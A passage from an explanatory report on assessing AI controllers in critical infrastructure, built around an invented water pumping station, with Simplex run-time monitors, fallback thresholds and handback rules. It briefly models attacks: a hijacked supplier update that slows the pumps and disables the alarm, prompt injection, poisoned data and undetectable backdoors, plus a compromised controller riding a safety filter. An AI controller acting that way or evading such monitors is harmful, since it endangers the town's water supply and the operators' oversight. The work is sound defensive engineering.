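The assessor then records what each component can read, recommend and command. This record should show what the component's account and network connection permit, because the manual describes only the intended use. A forecasting tool may log in with an account that can also change settings in a PLC. An attacker who takes over the tool gets that permission too, even if the tool has never used it.

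The same map should include connections to suppliers, maintenance contractors and other sites. Freeman and colleagues warn about operators using the same equipment at every site. A utility may buy one brand of field device for all its substations so that its technicians have less to learn. But malicious code written for that device could disable it across the whole service area, and the utility might not have enough staff to replace every unit. The same reasoning applies to a utility that runs the same AI controller at all its pumping stations.

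The completed map is a security risk because an attacker who obtains it gains knowledge that previously only insiders had. The CCE documents call for a data protection plan before the team starts collecting information, with access limited to people who need it. Staff should not paste the map into an outside chatbot to get a summary.

### Modelling attacks

Security specialists describe attacks in terms of tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage) and techniques (the ways of achieving them). MITRE maintains two public catalogues relevant to AI in infrastructure. One is ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) describes as a knowledge base that draws on real-world observations. Its version for industrial control systems, ATT&CK for ICS, includes tactics such as impairing process control and blocking the alarms and safety functions that would normally respond.

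The other catalogue, ATLAS, covers attacks on AI. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies as of September 2025. That version added a grade for the evidence behind each technique, because some techniques have worked only in research. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) is a newer edition of the same data, so an assessor should note which edition a threat model uses.

An assessor could need both catalogues to describe an attack on the pumping station. An attacker might take over an account at the AI supplier, alter an update so that the pumps run too slowly, and then disable the low-level alarm. ATLAS helps describe how the attacker reaches and changes the model, and ATT&CK for ICS covers the alarm and the loss of water. The assessor writes out several such paths and looks for steps they share. MITRE (2026) used this approach on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and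 identified "chokepoint" techniques that attackers rely on. At the pumping station, many of the paths pass through the speed command, so a fixed limit on that command could reduce the harm from several attacks.

Thapa and colleagues propose five dimensions of risk, because lists of techniques don't show how damage spreads or who can stop it. Capability emergence covers the new means of attack and defence that AI makes possible. Infiltration pathways are the ways compromised data, models or suppliers' components get into the system. Cross-system propagation is the spread of a failure to other systems. Control authority concerns who actually determines what happens, whether people, the AI or an attacker. Response capacity is the organisation's ability to detect, contain and recover from a failure.

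Thapa and colleagues apply the dimensions to their scenario of an unsafe switching action on the grid. A conventional list of attacks might classify it as prompt injection, supply-chain compromise or deception of the operator. The dimensions link these parts and also cover the lack of agreement between the vendor and the operator on who should respond, which attack labels leave out.

The researchers first fixed the five dimensions, then divided each into ten questions and sorted their sources by question. They acknowledge that this took much interpretation and that starting with fixed dimensions may lead them to overlook dangers that fit none of them. The number of sources on a danger measures how much people write about it, not how often it happens. The framework deals with large general-purpose models, but four of its dimensions apply to a pump controller with little change. The fifth,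 capability emergence, matters less for such a controller.

### Finding unsafe commands

Some accidents happen without an attacker or a broken part. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is a method for finding dangers in how a system's parts control one another. The analyst first names the losses to prevent and diagrams who commands what and which information comes back. The analyst then checks each command for four kinds of error: it is missing when needed, it is given when it does harm, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or too short a time. Finally, the analyst works out how each error could happen.

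The command to run the pumps at full speed can go wrong in four ways. The AI may fail to give it when the tank is down to 1,000 m³ and morning demand is rising, or do harm by giving it when the tank already holds 1,900 m³. It may give the command too late if it waits for cheap electricity and starts refilling only after the evening peak has begun. It may also keep the pumps running too long if the sensor sticks at 1,200 m³.

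The diagram can also expose a problem in how the AI and the float switch interact. Suppose the switch cuts the power at 1,980 m³ and restores it automatically once the water drops a little. If the sensor is still stuck, the AI still commands full speed, so the pumps restart and soon lose power again. This cycle may repeat for hours and wear out the motors, even though the switch works as designed and so does the AI, given the reading it receives. Testing the model on past data could not reveal this problem, because those data do not include the switch's response to the model's commands.

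STPA also treats people and suppliers as controllers, so it covers unsafe actions such as an operator switching off the AI too late or a supplier sending an update in the middle of a storm. However, it produces no probabilities, and it can miss a connection that the analyst left out of the diagram. It is also less helpful for analyzing the inside of a trained model. An engineer can trace a bad PLC command to a particular rule, but may be unable to trace a neural network's error any further than the wrong output. Only testing can show when such errors are likely.

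### Testing with the AI wrong and with the AI gone

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects real controllers to a computer that simulates the plant in real time. At the pumping station, engineers would attach the AI controller and the PLC to a simulated tank, which they could let overflow or run dry without harm. Because the controllers are real, the test can reveal faults that a pure software simulation misses, such as a speed command in the wrong units. But the results depend on how accurately the simulation matches the plant, and simulated sensors work perfectly unless the testers make them drift, stick and fail.

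A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission. MITRE (2026) has begun turning ATLAS into scripted attacks that other red teams can repeat. The initial scenarios include prompt injection against organisations' chatbots, which is useful for testing a control-room assistant but not a pump controller. Thapa and colleagues would like test environments that include old equipment, vendor-controlled parts, operators' real procedures and little time to intervene. Testers would measure whether an attack succeeds, how fast staff contain it and whether the fallback starts safely. They would also combine attacks, such as poisoned data with a misleading document. Thapa and colleagues list these environments as future work, so an operator will probably have to build its own.

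The most direct way to test a fallback is to switch off the AI. Shelby argues that a fallback is not a control if it is documented but has no resources, and calls it "fictional" if the manual process it relies on has deteriorated. A clean shutdown is the easiest case because everyone knows the AI is off, so testers should also freeze its output at the last value, or make it gradually worse, and measure how long staff take to notice. They should run these tests on the simulator first.

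### Deciding what is good enough

Thapa and colleagues offer five assurance criteria for judging whether a safeguard will be useful in real infrastructure. One is the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to effective containment, including the time people take to check the alarm, find someone with the authority to decide, and act. At the pumping station, the water can rise from 1,600 m³ to the float switch in 57 minutes. A detector that raises an alarm within a minute won't stop the water from reaching the switch if the only person who can respond lives an hour away.

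The other criteria concern explanations, robustness, suppliers and incidents. An explanation should help an operator decide whether to trust, override or abandon a recommendation, which a chart of the model's internal weights rarely does. Robustness means staying safe under combined attacks and stress. For suppliers, the operator needs to know what each component depends on and be able to return quickly to an earlier version. Incident plans should cover how to isolate a suspect model and preserve its inputs and outputs as evidence. Thapa and colleagues give no numbers for these criteria, so each operator has to set its own.

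UK financial regulators already require something similar. Banks and other firms must set an impact tolerance for each important service, which is the maximum tolerable disruption, often expressed as a length of time. Shelby would add a limit on wrong output, because a service that degrades unnoticed does not count as down.

The pumping station could tolerate an AI outage of several weeks if the PLC works, because the main cost would be higher electricity bills. For wrong output, the tolerance could be the table's limit of three low days a week. That limit would catch a slow drift in demand well before the tank reached the low-level alarm at 700 m³, but it would miss a false sensor reading because the staff would be relying on the same sensor. They need a second source for that, such as regularly checking a plain gauge on the tank.

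Shelby sorts components by criticality and substitutability to decide which deserve the most effort. Criticality is how much the service would suffer if the component failed. A component is substitutable if another model could replace it with acceptable effort, degradable if the service could continue in a reduced or non-AI form, and irreducible if there is no workable alternative. Tier 1 contains critical components that are irreducible. Tier 2 contains critical components that are substitutable or degradable, and the firm has to rehearse switching to the replacement or the reduced service. Tier 3 components are irreducible but not critical, and the firm should watch that they don't become critical. Tier 4 components are neither critical nor hard to replace, and ordinary monitoring is enough.

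Shelby's examples come from finance. A customer assistant falls into Tier 2 if the company still has a contact centre that can handle the calls. A model that monitors payments falls into Tier 1 if the company has shut down the rules engine it replaced. Both examples apply easily to infrastructure, because the matrix depends on whether the service can continue, not on what the service is. The AI pump controller is in Tier 2 as long as the PLC works, and moves to Tier 1 once someone scraps the PLC.

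Banks can often correct a wrong decision afterwards, but a utility can't undo an injury or quickly replace a wrecked turbine, so limits on wrong output have to be stricter where the damage is physical. Replacing one supplier's model with another's also takes longer in a plant, because engineers must test the new model with the actual equipment. Infrastructure operators should therefore be more cautious than banks about calling a component substitutable. A component can also be degradable in one kind of failure and irreducible in another. For example, the PLC can replace an AI controller that has crashed, but it can't help if the sensor they share is wrong.

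### Reassessing after changes

An assessment applies to one version of a system. An operator can keep a fixed set of test cases with known acceptable answers and run it after every announced update, and at regular intervals to catch unannounced ones. If the answers change, the operator should repeat the analysis of unsafe commands and the tests that the change affects.

The risk can also change while the model stays the same. Planners may at first read a forecast only as background, and managers may later use it to set the pump schedule automatically. In Shelby's example of the customer assistant, the assistant moves towards Tier 1 if the company cuts its contact centre below the size the fallback needs, even if the software is unchanged.

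Governments need a similar view across many operators. The framework RAND Europe is developing with the UK AI Security Institute separates how exposed a sector is to AI, where its fragility comes from, and how mature its protective measures are. Its detailed evidence comes from energy and water, with additional analysis of food and telecommunications. RAND Europe's description of the project contains no results, but the framework's three headings would also suit an operator's yearly review.

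### How much authority AI should have

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four ways of dividing authority between people and AI. In full automation, the system acts without routine human involvement. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a supervisor watches and can override it. With a human in the loop, it needs a person's approval for certain actions. With a human in command, people set the goals and limits and the AI works within them. One installation may use several of these for different tasks.

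Thapa and colleagues argue that high-risk, safety-critical or irreversible actions should default to bounded deployment, which limits what the AI may do, what it can connect to and how far the damage from a mistake can spread. For example, the operator might give the AI read-only access, require approval for certain commands and keep a way to reverse them. Sharma and Pursiainen favour combining machine capability with human judgement. They argue that AI copes with the kinds of variation found in its training data but struggles with cascading failures and crises that nobody foresaw.

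The main argument for faster autonomous control is that some disturbances on a power grid spread in milliseconds, so waiting for human approval amounts to doing nothing. Sharma and Pursiainen also accept that stress, too much information and bias make people's decisions worse in a crisis. An operator who approves hundreds of recommendations a day may stop reading them, and approval then adds delay without improving safety. Swissgrid already lets its Optimizer activate control energy automatically.

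The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sharma and Pursiainen accept full automation for balancing loads within milliseconds and for preventing cascading electrical failures, provided that safety limits and a fallback are in place. But the need for speed is a reason to automate, and only sometimes a reason to use AI. Protective relays have long followed fixed rules to disconnect faulty lines in a fraction of a second. The case for a trained model is stronger where the right action depends on patterns too complex for such rules.

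The harder disagreement is about rare emergencies, when people have the most trouble keeping up with events and conditions differ most from the model's training data. Neither side can settle this with a general argument, because the answer depends on how quickly the harm develops, whether someone can reverse a wrong action, and whether simple equipment can contain the damage if the model is wrong.

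Granting authority for particular actions is therefore better than granting it for a whole component. The AI at the pumping station can reasonably set pump speeds within fixed limits on its own, with a person supervising. A person should approve any change to the limits and any new version of the model. Water takes nearly an hour to rise from the tank's normal maximum to the float switch, so the argument that the AI must act within milliseconds does not justify giving it more authority.

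### Closed models, plants that cannot stop, and cost

Vendors often keep their models closed. Thapa and colleagues cite legal and contractual barriers to investigating proprietary models, and vendors who don't reveal where a model came from or how it handles data. Much of a system-level assessment can still go ahead, because assessors need access to the plant, not the inside of the model, to identify consequences, check permissions, analyse commands and switch off the AI. A buyer can also ask for advance notice of updates, the right to refuse them and access to logs after an incident.

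These measures can't prove that a closed model has no backdoor, because testers can only try a limited number of inputs. Shelby also concedes that degradation is considerably harder to monitor in a model behind an external interface. If an operator can't inspect a model or contain the effects of its worst command by other means, the operator should use the model only for advice, not for control.

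Many plants cannot stop for tests, and Thapa and colleagues note that operators can rarely take energy and water systems offline. Testers can do some of the work in a simulator. They can also run the AI in shadow mode, where it receives live data but its commands are logged instead of sent to the equipment. Shadow mode shows what the AI would have done at each moment, but not how its mistakes would have built up, because the logged commands don't affect the plant.

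Short tests on the running plant are sometimes possible. At night, when the town draws 200 m³ an hour, a tank holding 1,600 m³ takes three hours to fall to 1,000 m³, even if the PLC doesn't start and all the pumps stop. The staff can therefore switch off the AI for an hour and still have time to correct a problem. A power grid leaves much less time for this, so its operator may have to test on spare equipment or during planned maintenance.

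Cost is a serious obstacle for small operators. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021), its Tier 1 engagements are for organisations whose services are highly critical to national security, which probably excludes a small town's water utility. Oberhaus reports that the laboratory also offers training to companies that want to apply the method themselves, and has licensed the method to 11 commercial companies. Crichton and colleagues recommend that operators help one another, for example by sharing staff in emergencies and vetting products together.

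A small utility can learn a lot from a smaller assessment. An engineer with up-to-date drawings can work through the first four steps on paper, and one night-time test will show whether the PLC still works. The utility can then use Shelby's tiers to help reserve expensive testing for the components that could stop the service.

### Whether assessments reduce incidents

The developers have not shown that these methods reduce incidents. Oberhaus reports more than 35 CCE engagements and over $40 million in federal funding since 2018, and calls the first trial, with the utility Florida Power and Light, a success that fundamentally changed how the company operated its digital systems. But the article comes from the laboratory that developed the method and gives no incident rates from before and after the trial. Thapa and colleagues present their criteria as analytical requirements, and Shelby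 describes the matrix as a qualitative tool whose thresholds still need calibration.

Such proof would be hard to obtain even for a method that works well. Suppose 35 organisations each have a 2% chance of a serious incident each year. They would have about seven incidents in ten years, and a method that halved the risk would reduce this to three or four. Chance alone could easily produce that difference. Organisations that volunteer for an assessment may also have been more careful than others from the start.

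Getting operators to adopt such assessments is a separate problem. According to MITRE, a decade of voluntary cybersecurity guidance in the United States did not lead to a common minimum set of practices across infrastructure sectors, and the most progress came in sectors with a history of security regulation. An operator can at least measure what an assessment changes at its own site by counting the AI components that were missing from its register, timing how long staff take to contain a simulated failure, and recording whether the service continued each time they switched off the AI.

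## How does a system take control away from the AI in time?

The water at the invented pumping station can rise from its normal maximum of 1,600 m³ to the overflow point of 2,000 m³ in an hour. An automatic switchover can act much faster than a person who has to drive to the station, but if it starts too late, the tank will overflow even though the fallback works. If it starts earlier than necessary, the operator loses the benefit of the AI.

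### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a well-established engineering design for this problem. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), it began as a way to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update control software while the systems were running. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the underlying idea in "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity" (2001).

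In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the switch to a fallback with two programs that sort a list. One is slow but simple enough to prove correct, while the other is fast but too complicated to verify. The computer runs the fast program first, and a small checker tests whether the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct and usually fast.

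A command to a pump is harder to check, because there may be no way to tell whether it is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would leave the plant in. A Simplex system has a complex controller, a simple trusted controller and a runtime monitor. In each control cycle, the complex controller proposes a command, and the monitor calculates where it would take the plant. If the trusted controller could still keep the plant safe from there, the monitor lets the command through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the monitor blocks it and puts the trusted controller in charge.

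Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its normal flight controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses Boeing 747 control laws that had been in service for more than 25 years. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions the secondary controller can handle. Engineers trust the older technology because they understand it well, which is also the argument for keeping the old PLC at the pumping station.

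Foo's slides *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which summarise Sha's 2001 article, stress that reliability depends more on a simple and reliable core than on components that differ from each other. A second AI model from another supplier would therefore not do the same job as a simple core.

Sha requires that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple parts, and that the simple parts run on time and work despite every fault the designers assumed could occur. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the trusted controller run correctly in every control cycle. If they share a computer with the AI, a software crash could stop all three.

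### Where the fallback can still recover

The monitor needs a precise definition of "still able to keep the plant safe". *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) starts with the admissible states, which are those that satisfy every safety constraint and operating limit. The recoverable set, R, is a smaller set within them. If the trusted controller takes over in any state in R, every later state is also in R:

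x(t₀) ∈ R ⇒ x(t) ∈ R for all t ≥ t₀

Here x is the state of the plant, such as its levels, speeds and temperatures, and t₀ is the time of the switchover.

A car approaching a wall shows why the two sets differ. Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. From a speed v, it needs v²/10 metres to stop. At 20 metres per second it needs 40 metres, so its state is recoverable. At 25 metres per second it needs 62.5 metres, so a crash is inevitable, although the state is still admissible because the car has not hit anything yet. A monitor therefore has to take control while the state is still recoverable, rather than wait for the car to touch the wall.

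Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the switching rule in a simple form. Let F(x, u) be the state that follows when the plant is in state x and receives command u. The rule is:

- if F(x, u_AI) ∈ R, apply u_AI, the AI's command
- otherwise, apply u_b, the trusted controller's command

If the plant starts in R, this keeps it there indefinitely. An AI command gets through only if it leads to another state in R, and the trusted controller's command always leads to one, by the definition of R. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the operator can replace or update the model without redoing the proof, provided that the plant and the trusted controller stay the same.

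Real monitors need a margin because measurements are imprecise and switching takes time. A common method is to shrink R by the furthest the state can move in one control cycle.

Engineers can work out R beforehand and store its boundary, so the run-time check is very quick. For complicated plants, this may be too difficult or may produce a region much smaller than the true one. Alternatively, the system can simulate the trusted controller's response in every cycle and check whether it would succeed. Hobbs and colleagues note that simulation adapts more easily to changing surroundings, but its predictions become less reliable the further ahead they extend.

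Both methods depend on a description of the plant that may stop being accurate. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system behaves and so invalidate the original design. If an electrical contact at the pumping station sticks and the pumps keep running after a stop command, the recoverable set is much smaller than the engineers calculated.

### When the pumping station has to switch

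The tank is simple enough for the engineers to calculate R by hand. The limit is 2,000 m³, and the fallback stops the pumps when the level is high. The town always draws some water, so the level falls as soon as the pumps stop, and the only danger is the water that arrives before then.

Suppose that detecting the problem and stopping the pumps takes 6 minutes, or 0.1 hours. The tank gains at most 400 m³ an hour, so it can gain 40 m³ in that time. The true volume must therefore be no more than 1,960 m³ when the 6 minutes begin. The level sensor may also be wrong by up to 40 m³, so a true volume of 1,960 m³ could appear as 1,920 m³. The monitor has to switch at a reading of

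2,000 − (400 × 0.1) − 40 = 1,920 m³

or below.

In the worst case, this threshold lets the water reach the float switch, which cuts the power at 1,980 m³. If the operator wants to keep the float switch as a last barrier that a normal switchover never triggers, the same calculation with 1,980 m³ as the limit gives a threshold of 1,900 m³.

The threshold also depends heavily on how quickly the pumps can be stopped. If stopping them took an hour because a person had to travel to the station, the threshold would fall from 1,920 to 1,560 m³. That is inside the tank's normal range, so the operator would have to interrupt the AI on ordinary days. A better sensor would help less, since reducing its error from 40 to 10 m³ would raise the threshold only to 1,950 m³.

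The 40 m³ allowance covers ordinary sensor inaccuracy, but a sensor stuck at 1,000 m³ would defeat this monitor, because the calculation is reliable only when the error stays within what the engineers allowed for.

### Correcting a command instead of replacing the controller

A fixed threshold is set on the assumption that the AI might command full speed at any moment, which is sometimes stricter than necessary. For example, at a reading of 1,930 m³, a command to pump 150 m³ an hour is harmless because the town draws at least 200 m³ an hour.

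Hobbs and colleagues use the term run time assurance for the wider family of methods that check a controller's commands during operation and change the unsafe ones. Besides Simplex, it includes filters that make the smallest correction needed for safety. Such a filter solves a small optimisation problem in every cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_AI‖² subject to dh/dt + α(h) ≥ 0

The function h measures how much room the plant has left before it reaches the boundary of the safe region. It is positive inside the region and zero at the boundary. The function α is also zero at the boundary and increases with h. The constraint lets the plant approach the boundary, but the maximum speed of approach falls to zero as h does.

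At the pumping station, h can be 1,920 minus the level reading y, and α(h) can be 2h per hour. The room shrinks at the rate at which the pumps deliver water minus the rate at which the town uses it. With the town's minimum draw of 200 m³ an hour, the constraint becomes a limit on the pump flow:

u ≤ 200 + 2 × (1,920 − y)

Up to a reading of 1,720 m³, the filter changes nothing because the limit is at least 600 m³ an hour, the most the pumps can deliver. The limit falls to 400 m³ an hour at 1,820 m³ and to 200 m³ an hour at 1,920 m³. If the engineers use h instead of 2h, the filter intervenes more gently but starts at 1,520 m³, which is within the normal range. Hobbs and colleagues describe the same trade-off between an early, gradual correction and a late, abrupt one.

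Filters avoid sudden changes that can wear out equipment. But they need more computation and a usable mathematical model of the plant, and they leave the AI in control. A faulty or compromised controller that always commands full speed could hold the tank near 1,920 m³ for weeks while the filter reduced every command. The operator should therefore treat frequent corrections as a reason to switch to the fallback.

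### From aviation standards to learned controllers

Aviation has a formal standard for run time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021) presents it as an alternative to showing at the design stage that a complex function is safe. The standard covers unmanned aircraft and uses a safety monitor that observes the complex function, its effect on the aircraft, or both. If the function works incorrectly or is driving the aircraft towards an unsafe state, the monitor must disengage it and start a recovery function. The first version, published in 2017, was based on Simplex, and Hobbs and colleagues report that the 2021 revision also allows filters. A water utility can copy this structure, but it would still need its own evidence that the monitor suits its plant.

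The approach fits trained models well because they are often too complex for engineers to prove safe. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) emphasises that the safe controller does not have to do everything the learned controller does. The PLC at the pumping station only has to keep enough water in the tank, and it can ignore electricity prices.

Some recent work tries to improve the backup controller. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) criticises existing methods for guaranteeing that the plant will become safe with no deadline and only from a small range of states. It proposes a way to design backup controllers that recover in time and from the largest possible region of states. In infrastructure, a larger recoverable region lets the AI operate more freely before the monitor has to step in.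 *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) concludes that the way engineers describe this region limits the switching rules they can use.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the requirement to prove the backup safe in advance by checking its proposed plan at run time. If the plan passes, the system stores it. If the backup later produces a bad plan, the system follows the last good one. In one case study, neural networks prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The result depends on the checks and the model of the aircraft. For a utility that already has a readable PLC program, replacing it with a second neural network would add complexity for little benefit.

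Hobbs and colleagues also warn that run time assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and, where cybersecurity is a concern, more targets for an attacker. They advise against it when a simple controller can meet the requirements. The pumping station's operator should therefore ask whether the AI saves enough electricity to justify both the model and the monitor around it.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

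The best-documented success of the Simplex approach is the US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control from the human pilot when a fighter aircraft is about to hit the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, reports that flying into terrain accounts for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The system on the F-16 uses satellite positioning and a digital terrain map. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to recover now, and compares that path with the height of the ground plus a safety buffer. When the path reaches the buffer, the system rolls the aircraft until its wings are level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It returns control once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

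In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An audible warning and the instructor's radio calls had no effect. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

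Before the system entered service, a test team made about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Both organisations helped develop the system. Their counts also don't show how many crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, the 2016 case is strong evidence that a simple, automatic manoeuvre can work after warnings have failed. The Air Force added the system to the F-35 in 2019, and the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows staff maintaining it on F-16s in March 2026.

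Hobbs and colleagues list the design requirements in an unusual order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. For instance, the system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, and pilots can interrupt it or switch it off. It must also stay inactive if a subsystem it needs has failed, which leaves the pilot in control. An infrastructure operator should often choose the opposite default. If the monitor over an AI controller fails, control should go to the fallback, because nobody can tell whether the AI's commands are safe.

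### DeepMind's data-centre cooling controller

Google and its AI company DeepMind applied similar ideas to a trained model. In 2016 they introduced a system that recommended settings for the cooling equipment in Google's data centres. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that it reduced the energy used for cooling by around 40%, but staff had to carry out its recommendations by hand. The staff found this too much work, and by 2018 an AI controller was operating the cooling directly in several data centres.

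*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes an AI system that controlled data centre cooling. Every five minutes, cloud software collected readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different actions would affect energy use. The system discarded low-confidence actions, then chose the most efficient one that satisfied the operators' safety constraints. The data centre's local control system checked the command against its own constraints before carrying it out.

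If the AI violated a constraint, the system moved automatically to a neutral state. Operators could also leave AI control at any time, and the data centre then returned to its previous conventional rules. The designers made these transfers gradual to prevent sudden changes. The same precaution makes sense at a pumping station, where an abrupt change of pump speed can send a pressure surge through the pipes. The PLC should read the current pump speed before it takes over and start from that speed.

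The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% over nine months. This was less than the 40% reported for the recommendation system, and Gamble and Gao explain that they deliberately confined the AI to a narrower operating range for safety. These are the company's own figures from 2018, and they do not cover how often the fallback took over or how well it worked. Gamble and Gao describe limits and a return to conventional rules, but no calculation of a recoverable set.

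They hoped to bring the method to other industries, and some later adopted direct AI control, including on the Swiss grid and at the Fadhili gas plant.

### Poor decisions within the safe limits

A safety monitor acts only when the plant approaches a limit, so it can miss silent degradation. Suppose the AI at the pumping station drifts until it does most of its pumping when electricity is expensive. The tank stays between 1,000 and 1,600 m³, so the monitor never intervenes, and the town pays more for electricity. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish safety (freedom from harm) from reliability (consistent performance) and say that run time assurance is mainly for safety.

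The operator needs a second check that measures performance. For a simple tank, the operator can calculate from the recorded demand what the PLC would have done. If the AI has cost more than the PLC would have for four weeks in a row, the operator has no reason to keep it in control. This check can be slow because the harm builds up slowly. The comparison is harder for a power grid, since different commands would have changed the behaviour of many other parts of the grid.

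The two checks may also need different fallbacks. Hobbs and colleagues describe recovery controllers, which deal with an emergency and return control as soon as possible, and reversionary controllers, which take over the rest of the task with lower performance. Stopping the pumps to prevent an overflow is a recovery action. Long-term degradation requires a reversionary controller. The PLC can serve as one, filling the tank according to its fixed rules for as long as necessary.

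### Needless and repeated switching

Every safety margin increases the chance of switching away from the AI when nothing is wrong. Needless activations interrupt the service and can lead staff to disable the protection. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably make pilots turn Auto GCAS off.

The developers of that system measured how late an intervention should come. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From this, the developers derived the criterion that an automatic recovery does not count as a nuisance if it starts less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late, because an aware pilot would already have acted by then.

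The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on how much harm they do. Hobbs and colleagues contrast fighter aircraft with lifts, where reopening the doors unnecessarily is much better than closing them on a person. The pumping station is more like the lift, because a needless switch to the PLC mostly wastes some electricity. The operator can therefore set a cautious threshold. On a power grid, a needless switchover may itself disturb the balance between production and consumption.

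A monitor can also switch control back and forth repeatedly, which engineers call chatter. Suppose a faulty AI always commands full speed, and the monitor returns control to it once the tank has lost 20 m³. When the town draws 200 m³ an hour, the tank takes 6 minutes to lose that much and 3 minutes to regain it. Ignoring delays, the pumps would stop and start 160 times a day.

A common remedy is hysteresis, which means using a different threshold for returning control than for taking it away. If the AI gets control back only at 1,600 m³, each cycle takes 2 hours and 24 minutes, and the number of stops falls to ten a day. This protects the motors better, but the AI is still faulty. The monitor should therefore leave the PLC in charge until a person has investigated, for example after a second activation within a day.

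### Services that cannot simply stop

Some systems, such as aeroplanes in flight, cannot safely stop. Hobbs and colleagues therefore describe backup plans that end in a safe circling pattern, which an aeroplane can hold until it runs out of fuel. A spacecraft can move to an orbit that stays clear of other objects. In both cases, the fallback keeps the system within a safe pattern of movement, and R contains the states from which the system can reach that pattern.

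Essential services often can't stay stopped for long. If a monitor stops the pumps when the tank holds 1,920 m³ and nothing restarts them, a town drawing 500 m³ an hour will reduce the tank to 1,000 m³ in about 1 hour and 50 minutes. The PLC has to resume pumping before then.

The station therefore needs a lower threshold as well. Suppose the town never draws more than 500 m³ an hour and the operator wants to keep at least 700 m³ in reserve. If the AI has wrongly stopped the pumps and the switchover takes 6 minutes, the tank can lose 50 m³ in that time. The sensor reading can also be off by 40 m³, so the PLC has to take over before the reading falls below 790 m³. It then runs the pumps at 600 m³ an hour, which refills the tank even at peak demand.

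This calculation assumes that the pumps have electricity and start when the PLC commands them to. The recoverable set for a continuous service shrinks when working equipment, fuel or supplies are missing. If one pump is out for maintenance and the others can deliver only 400 m³ an hour, the PLC cannot keep up with a demand of 500 m³ an hour. The operator would then have to raise the threshold or take control away from the AI before the peak begins.

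A grid operator may have only a fraction of a second to respond, compared with minutes at the pumping station, so switching over after a fault may be too slow. It is safer to run the fallback continuously alongside the AI, ready to take over in the next control cycle, and to restrict the AI to operating states that the fallback can handle.

### Returning control to the AI

*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the trusted controller to stabilise the system before the monitor returns control. It enforces this with a dwell time, a minimum period under the trusted controller. With a dwell time T and a switchover at time t₀, the monitor may return control only if

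x ∈ R and t − t₀ ≥ T

Hobbs and colleagues call a system latched if the backup stays in control until a separate release condition is met. The condition may be the end of a fixed period, a particular state of the plant, or a decision by a person. An unlatched system returns control to the AI as soon as the warning condition disappears.

Auto GCAS can return control quickly because the pilot still has to fly the aircraft, and the danger may have come from a brief mistake. But when a PLC takes over from an AI controller and brings the tank back to a normal level, this shows only that the PLC works. The model, its data or its last update may still be faulty.

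The reason for the switchover should determine how the AI gets control back. If the network connection failed, the monitor can return control automatically once the connection has been stable for, say, an hour and the tank is between 1,000 and 1,600 m³. If the AI sent a command that would have overfilled the tank, the PLC should keep control until someone has found the cause. The AI can then run in shadow mode for a week while engineers check whether any of its commands would have triggered the monitor.

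A named person should approve returning control to the AI, and the AI should start with a lower limit on pump speed. If the supplier cannot explain the fault, the station can stay on the PLC and pay the higher electricity bill. A service whose fallback can last only a few hours has less time to wait, so its operator should decide before an emergency what evidence would be enough to return control to the AI.

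## Is the fallback independent of whatever made the AI fail?

The switchover at the pumping station depends on the old PLC working when the monitor hands control to it. But a stuck level sensor, for example, would give both the PLC and the AI a false reading. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event or flaw disables both the main system and its fallback.

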